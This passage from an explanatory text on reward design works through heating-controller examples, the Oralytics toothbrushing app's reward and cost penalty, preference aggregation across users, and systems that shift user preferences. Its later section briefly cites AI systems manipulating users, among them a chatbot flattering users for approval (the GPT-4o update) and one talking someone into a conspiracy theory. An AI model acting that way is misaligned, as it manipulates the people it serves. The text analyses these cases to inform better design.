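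There are also limits on what any assistant can learn efficiently. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study repeated games in which the person sees the true situation and the assistant sees only what the person does. Their algorithms eventually achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best pair of strategies would have earned. They prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. After T rounds, the bound on the average shortfall below 63% is proportional to about T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. These guarantees cover the hardest cases, and an assistant may do much better in an ordinary house.

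### Leaving the weights to the user

A designer can avoid some of this inference by preparing several policies and letting the user choose. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* keeps goods such as comfort and cost separate during training and finds good policies for many different weights. In the example with c between 0 and 3, three policies are enough, because one of them is best for every possible c. The controller can show the occupant what each would mean:

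| Choice | Comfort | Cost per evening | Best if c is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full heating | 10 | $12 | Above 1.5 |
| Moderate heating | 4 | $3 | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| Off | 0 | $0 | Below 0.75 |

The occupant never has to state a value for c, and can change the choice without retraining when a baby arrives or money gets tight. The dial in Panagopoulos and colleagues' heating controller offers the same freedom, but it shows a weight instead of the results this menu shows. A menu can also include compromises that no weighted sum would select, such as night setback in the draughty house described earlier.

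The controller can also learn about c from the choice. An occupant who understands the menu and picks moderate heating probably has a c between 0.75 and 1.5. If the price of gas doubles, moderate heating becomes worth 4c − 6, which is negative for every c in that range. The controller could then suggest leaving the furnace off, and the occupant could accept or refuse without starting again.

Menus get harder to use as the number of goods increases. With comfort, cost, noise and damp, there could be dozens of sensible policies, and few people would read them all. The designer could show three or four that differ widely and then offer variations on the one the occupant chooses, but this means asking some of the questions the menu was meant to avoid. The predicted results also have to be accurate. If moderate heating turns out to cost $6 instead of the amount shown on the menu, the occupant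 chose it based on wrong information.

### When the true reward is outside the set

All of these methods work with a set of possible rewards, and their guarantees hold only if the true reward is in that set. Suppose the occupant is frail and c is really 4. Moderate heating is then worth $13 and full heating $28, so the regret is $15, although the controller calculated a maximum of $9. A question still helps here, because the occupant will say that c is above 1.5 and the controller will switch to full heating.

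A missing term is harder to detect. Suppose c is 2, but full heating makes a noise that the occupant would pay $8 an evening to avoid. After learning that c is above 1.5, the controller chooses full heating and calculates a maximum regret of zero. With the noise included, full heating is worth nothing to this occupant and moderate heating is worth $5. Further questions about c would refine the controller's estimate of c but would not reveal the noise.

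A more flexible model only partly solves this. Perrault and Boutilier's controller can learn a comfort function of any shape, but only from the time, the date and the indoor and outdoor temperatures. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warn that if their robot represented terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would come close to the true reward.

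Contradictions between what an occupant says and does can reveal that the reward is missing something. No value of c fits an occupant who says that warmth is worth a lot but turns down the furnace every night. A program that allows for mistakes may treat this as random error, so the designer should have it check whether the supposed mistakes follow a pattern. If they all happen when the furnace is running at full output, the controller should stop asking about temperature and ask the occupant what is wrong.

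## Keeping the reward right across users and over time

An occupant who gets one question a week from a heating controller will probably answer it. After a month of daily questions, the same occupant may swipe them away unread. Every question or reminder takes some of the user's attention, and people also *habituate*, responding less to a message the more often they see it. Most of this harm comes later, so a reward based on each message's immediate effect will not include it.

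### A reward for toothbrushing

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. A toothbrush with sensors records each session, and twice a day a learning algorithm decides whether to send a message. The message might give feedback on earlier brushing or announce that the user has won a small gift.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the quality of a session as

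Q = min(seconds brushed − seconds of excess pressure, 180)

Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 110. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap at 180 keeps the algorithm from increasing its reward by making people brush too much.

The algorithm learns from Q − C, where C is the burden of a message. C is zero when the app sends nothing. When it sends a message, C is the sum of two penalties:

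- ξ₁, if the user's recent quality is above 111 and the recent message rate is above 0.5
- ξ₂, if the recent message rate is above 0.8, however well the user brushes

Both recent figures are averages over the past week's 14 decisions, weighted toward the later ones. The 111-second figure is the median brushing time from an earlier study. Experts chose the two message rates, assuming that people who already brush well tire of messages sooner.

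The table applies the formula to three invented users, for whom a message is assumed to add 20 seconds to the next session. Both ξ₁ and ξ₂ are set to 100, the value that Trella and colleagues planned to use, subject to revision.

| User | Recent quality | Recent message rate | Cost of a message | Change in reward from sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brushes well, gets many messages | 125 | 0.6 | 100 | −80 |
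| Brushes badly, gets as many | 60 | 0.6 | 0 | +20 |
| Brushes badly, gets messages almost every time | 60 | 0.9 | 100 | −80 |

A good brusher with a message rate of 0.9 would incur both penalties, which total 200. A message is very unlikely to add 100 seconds of brushing, so penalties of this size work more like limits on messaging than amounts to weigh against its benefit.

### Why a simple algorithm needs the penalty

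Oralytics uses a *contextual bandit*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the user's current state and only the immediate reward of each action, so its discount factor is effectively zero. Suppose a message adds 10 seconds tonight but makes each of the next five messages 3 seconds less effective. An algorithm that planned ahead would not send the message, because the later loss of 15 seconds outweighs the gain of 10. A bandit that learned from Q alone would send it, because only the immediate gain would affect its choice.

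A planning algorithm would also have to learn how each message changes the user's later behaviour. Trella and colleagues didn't expect to have enough data for that, since each participant provides only 140 decisions and brushing varies a lot from day to day. So they kept the bandit and used C as "a crude proxy" for the future loss. They still judge the algorithm by Q, which keeps the goal separate from C, the term added to help the algorithm learn, as Knox recommends for reward shaping.

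The researchers had no data on how people respond to the messages, so they tuned ξ₁ and ξ₂ in simulation. They modelled the brushing of 13 people from an earlier study without messages, then drew each simulated user's response to messages at random. Whenever a user passed the thresholds in the cost formula, the simulation cut that response to 80%, 50% or 0% for a week. The response then recovered, unless the user was past the thresholds again.

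For each pair of penalty values, Trella and colleagues simulated 100 trials with 72 users. They measured total brushing quality for the average user and for the user at the 25th percentile. Setting both penalties to zero gave the worst result in every comparison. Stronger habituation favoured larger penalties. For the user at the 25th percentile, the best ξ₁ was zero, because people who brush badly rarely reach 111 seconds. They chose 100 for both penalties as a compromise.

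This was an easy test for the penalty to pass, because the simulated users habituated at exactly the thresholds that the formula penalises. The result supports the penalty if the experts are right about when people tire of messages, but the simulation didn't test whether they are.

### What the trial found

The main trial ran in Los Angeles from September 2023 to July 2024, with 79 participants for 70 days each. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether the algorithm had learned when messages help, using the 72 participants whose data the system had saved correctly. To check whether apparent learning could be due to chance, they simulated the trial 500 times with messages making no difference in the situation they were examining.

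| Time | Recent quality | Recent message rate | Opened the app the day before? | What the algorithm appeared to learn | Likely to be luck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | A message helps | No |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | A message doesn't help | No |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | A message helps | Yes |

The result for good brushers is hard to interpret because it may partly reflect the designers' own assumption. The algorithm learned from the penalised reward, and it predicts the benefit of a message with a weighted sum, which can't represent a penalty that begins suddenly at a threshold. Penalties for people who brush for more than 111 seconds and have a message rate above 50% would therefore also lower its prediction for someone who brushes for 100 seconds and has a message rate of 45%.

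The paper doesn't report whether messages improved brushing overall, which was the trial's main question and the subject of a separate planned analysis.

A later audit found a problem that the cost term doesn't address. The app timed its messages by the usual brushing times participants gave at the start, but they often brushed at other times. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,319 half-days in which the app sent a message. Participants didn't brush at all in 1,511 of them. They had already brushed when the message arrived in about 860, and the message came first in only about 950.

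A late message takes the user's attention but can't improve a brushing session that is already over. It also weakens the evidence, because the algorithm evaluates the message using brushing that happened before it.

The audit also suggests that the larger threshold hardly mattered. The app sent messages in 34% of half-days. If it had sent them independently at that rate, a user's recent message rate would have passed 0.5 about one time in eight and 0.8 almost never. The algorithm's settings made it send about 30% of the time even when it predicted no benefit either way, so the low rate isn't evidence that the penalty worked.

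During the trial, staff also checked every day how many messages each participant was getting. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) warns that too many messages can lead to burden, habituation and dropout, while too few take away the benefit of the treatment. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff never found the algorithm assigning an unreasonable number.

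Monitoring caught engineering faults. Staff noticed that very few participants had any messages scheduled, and traced this to a server that had sent blank schedules. Two outages of the learning system affected 23 and 24 participants, whose phones fell back on a stored schedule covering the rest of the trial. But a count of messages doesn't measure annoyance, so the staff's dashboard would not have shown a problem if a participant found three messages a week infuriating.

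### Two people and one thermostat

Oralytics can treat each user separately, but people in the same living room have to share its temperature. Suppose one of two occupants is frail and likes 22 degrees, while the other likes 18. Each one's discomfort grows with the square of the difference between the actual temperature and the one they like, and the frail occupant's grows three times as fast. The designer could minimise average discomfort, minimise the discomfort of whoever is worse off, or let the occupants take turns.

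| Rule | Temperature | Frail occupant's discomfort | Other occupant's discomfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average | 21 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Best for the worse-off | 20.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.9 |
| Taking turns | 22 and 18 on alternate days | 24 | 8 | 32 |

Taking turns does badly here because a compromise is available and large misses hurt much more than small ones. It makes more sense when no middle option exists. If one person would pay $2 a night to have the bedroom window open and the other would pay $3 to have it shut, the average rule shuts it every night. Over 30 nights, one person loses $60 and the other loses nothing. If they take turns, they lose $30 and $45, which is more in total but more evenly shared.

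To apply the first two rules, the designer must know that the frail occupant's discomfort grows three times as fast. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can't supply this number, because it leaves the unit of each person's utility open. The designer has to compare the two people on some other grounds, such as medical advice. If the designer relies on what the occupants say, either can shift the temperature in their favor by exaggerating. A frail occupant who claims that their discomfort grows six times as fast moves the average rule's temperature from 21 degrees to 21.4, and the worse-off rule's from 20.5 to 20.8. Taking turns doesn't require this comparison, so exaggerated claims don't affect it.

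A common fix is to rescale everyone's utility so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. This limits exaggeration, but it also erases real differences in how much outcomes affect people. If a cold night is the worst outcome for two people, it would score 0 for both, even if one ends up in hospital and the other only has to put on socks.

### What a pooled reward model learns

A designer who fits one reward model to many people's comparisons has also chosen a rule for combining their preferences, perhaps without realising it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell identified this rule in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They studied differences between people that the data don't record, which they call *hidden context*. If the training data compare every pair of options equally often, the fitted model ranks options by *Borda count*, which is how often each option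 wins against the alternatives.

Suppose 60% of households like 21 degrees best, then 19, then 17, and the other 40% like 19 best, then 17, then 21. Households always choose the temperature they prefer from those offered, and the data don't record which group a household belongs to.

| Option | Wins against 21 | Wins against 19 | Wins against 17 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 degrees | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
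| 19 degrees | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| 17 degrees | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The model ranks 19 degrees first. If the designer had asked only about 21 and 19, the model would have ranked 21 first, because 60% of households prefer it. Adding evenings at 17 degrees, which is nobody's favourite, changes the winner. The ranking also doesn't depend on how strongly people feel, so it would be the same if the 40% found 21 degrees unbearable.

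Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model predict a range of scores for each option instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign to the designer that people may disagree, and a cautious system can avoid options that some of them would score very badly. Using this method on chatbots, the researchers found hidden context in the training data and made the chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training.

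### One model for everyone or one for each person

Separate reward models avoid mixing data from users who disagree, but each model has far less data. Trella and colleagues compared a shared model with separate ones by re-running the Oralytics trial in simulation. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 with a model for each participant. Users at the 25th percentile scored 43.0 either way. The researchers conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but a 0.3-second gain is too small to matter for dental health. A better reason to pool is that it did not lower brushing quality in the simulation and lets the algorithm make informed choices for new users.

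Newer evidence suggests that personal models help more when people differ more. In Blair and colleagues' 2025 experiments, personal networks did clearly better than a shared one on respectful behaviour, but only slightly better on the self-driving car dilemmas, where people agreed more. A personal model can still be poor, like the comfort models that Ihianle and colleagues fitted in 2026.

A designer can also combine the approaches by starting with the group's average and moving towards the individual's own data as it arrives. For a preferred temperature, the estimate would be

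n/(n + k) × the person's average answer + k/(n + k) × the group's average

Here n is the number of answers from that person, and k is the variance of one person's answers divided by the variance between people. Suppose the group's average is 21 degrees, people's ideal temperatures have a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, and one person's answers have a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Then k is 9/2.25, or 4. If the person's answers average 18 degrees, the estimate is 19.5 degrees after four answers and 18.3 after 36.

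MiWaves, an app that aims to reduce cannabis use among young adults, learns a reward model with one part shared across users and another specific to each user. Gullapalli and colleagues use a similar method to time messages in a follow-up trial of Oralytics. They predict when each participant will brush their teeth, starting from what they learned about earlier participants.

Among the first 20 people to finish, brushing followed within three hours of the predicted time in 59% of half-days, compared with 49% for the brushing times the same people had given at the start. The improvement was statistically significant only for windows of three hours or longer. Some of it may have come from the messages themselves, which were sent only at the predicted times and could have prompted people to brush. In the earlier trial's data, the method did worse than the fixed times for a participant with a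 very irregular routine.

These results concern when people brush, not how well, so they support personalising timing more than personalising rewards. They still suggest using a shared model to learn effects that are similar across people, and a personal model to learn habits and tastes that show up clearly in an individual's own data.

### When the system changes what people want

A personal model that keeps learning will track its user's preferences even if the system has changed them. Suppose a controller can hold a house at 21 degrees, which the occupant likes, or at 18, which the occupant dislikes for a month and then comes to prefer. Comfort is worth 10 a month at the preferred temperature and 2 less for each degree away from it. Gas costs 6 a month at 21 degrees and 3 at 18. The table gives the total value over three months, judged by the occupant's preferences at different times.

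| Policy | Initial preferences | Current preferences, month by month | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 21 degrees | **12** | 12 | 12 |
| Hold the house at 18 | 3 | **15** | **21** |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They examine eight definitions of what a system should optimise when it can change its user's preferences, and find that each one either allows influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be useful. Simple cases show the trouble with the three standards in the table:

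- *Initial preferences* rule out welcome changes. Someone who doesn't care about brushing may become glad of the habit, but by this standard a program that helped them form it achieved nothing.
- *Current preferences* reward a system for making people easier to satisfy. A social network could make its users angrier and then earn credit for showing them the angry posts that they now want.
- *Final preferences* justify any change that the user ends up endorsing. A chatbot that talked someone into a conspiracy theory would get the convert's full approval.

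The numbers for the cooler house would be the same whether the occupant had bought a thicker jumper and become comfortable or had given up hope of being warm. Most people would welcome the first change and object to the second. To tell them apart, the designer needs information beyond the occupant's preferences, such as whether the occupant knew about the plan and could easily have stopped it.

A stricter standard would allow a change only if the person approves of it both before and after. This would keep the house at 21 degrees, since the occupant initially values the cooler house at only 3. But it would also reject a reminder that a user resents today but will appreciate next year.

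Limiting how far ahead the system plans removes one incentive to change what users want. In the first month, 21 degrees is worth 4 and 18 degrees is worth 1, so a controller that looked only one month ahead would keep the house at 21. But a system can change people without planning to. A chatbot that flatters users for an immediate thumbs-up, as the GPT-4o update did, could leave them wanting more flattery.

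For many systems, the most practical approach is to ask people in advance which changes they want. Oralytics participants joined a trial whose stated purpose was to improve their brushing. That justifies counting better habits as a success, but not making people unable to brush without a message. Asking in advance still lets people's initial preferences rule out a change, so the designer should ask again later and make any change easy to undo.

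### A monitoring routine

No single measurement can show that a reward is still right, but several together can reveal different ways for it to go wrong. The designer of a heating controller could use these:

| Check | What it could reveal | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| A measure kept out of training, such as damp | The reward is rising while the home gets worse | The designer starts tuning the reward to improve it |
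| The same short survey at random times | Discomfort that occupants don't act on | Unhappy people stop answering |
| Overrides per household | Temperatures that people reject | People give up on correcting the system |
| Dropout among everyone who started | Harm that the remaining users' ratings hide | People also leave because they move house |
| A published reward report | Assumptions that outsiders can challenge | Nobody updates it |

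Overrides and dropout are most useful when considered together. If both fall, the controller is probably improving, but if overrides fall while dropout rises, people may be giving up. The designer should also look separately at the worst-off quarter of households.

A survey can help tell adaptation from resignation if the controller also lets the occupant compare temperatures. In February, it could bring back September's temperature for a week and then ask which the occupant prefers. Someone who has adapted will probably choose the cooler house, while someone who has given up will probably want to keep the warmer one. The designer should repeat such questions when conditions change, for example after a new baby or a rise in gas prices.

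Researchers can measure burden if the system varies its actions somewhat at random. Oralytics kept the probability of a message between 20% and 80%, partly so that researchers could estimate its effect. They can compare the effect of a message after a quiet week with its effect after a busy one. If messages lose their effect once their rate reaches 0.4, the experts' threshold of 0.5 is too high. For a heating controller, the same comparison could show how many questions a week occupants will answer before they start to ignore them.

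*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed the *reward report*, a public document that describes what a system optimises, why its designers chose that goal and what they assumed. The designers update it as the system changes. A report for a heating controller would list the weight given to discomfort, whose comfort counts, known omissions such as noise, and each change to the formula with the evidence for it.

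The public records of Oralytics already allow some of this scrutiny. The trial's registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, describes ideal brushing as two sessions a day, each lasting two minutes and covering all four quadrants of the mouth. The reward is calculated from brushing time in seconds and pressure, but not quadrants, so a participant who gently brushes only the front teeth for two minutes scores 120. Trella and colleagues explain that they left out quadrants because the toothbrush had recorded them in only about 82% of sessions in a pilot study. Since they published both the formula and the reason, a dentist could argue that the reward should include quadrants despite the missing data.
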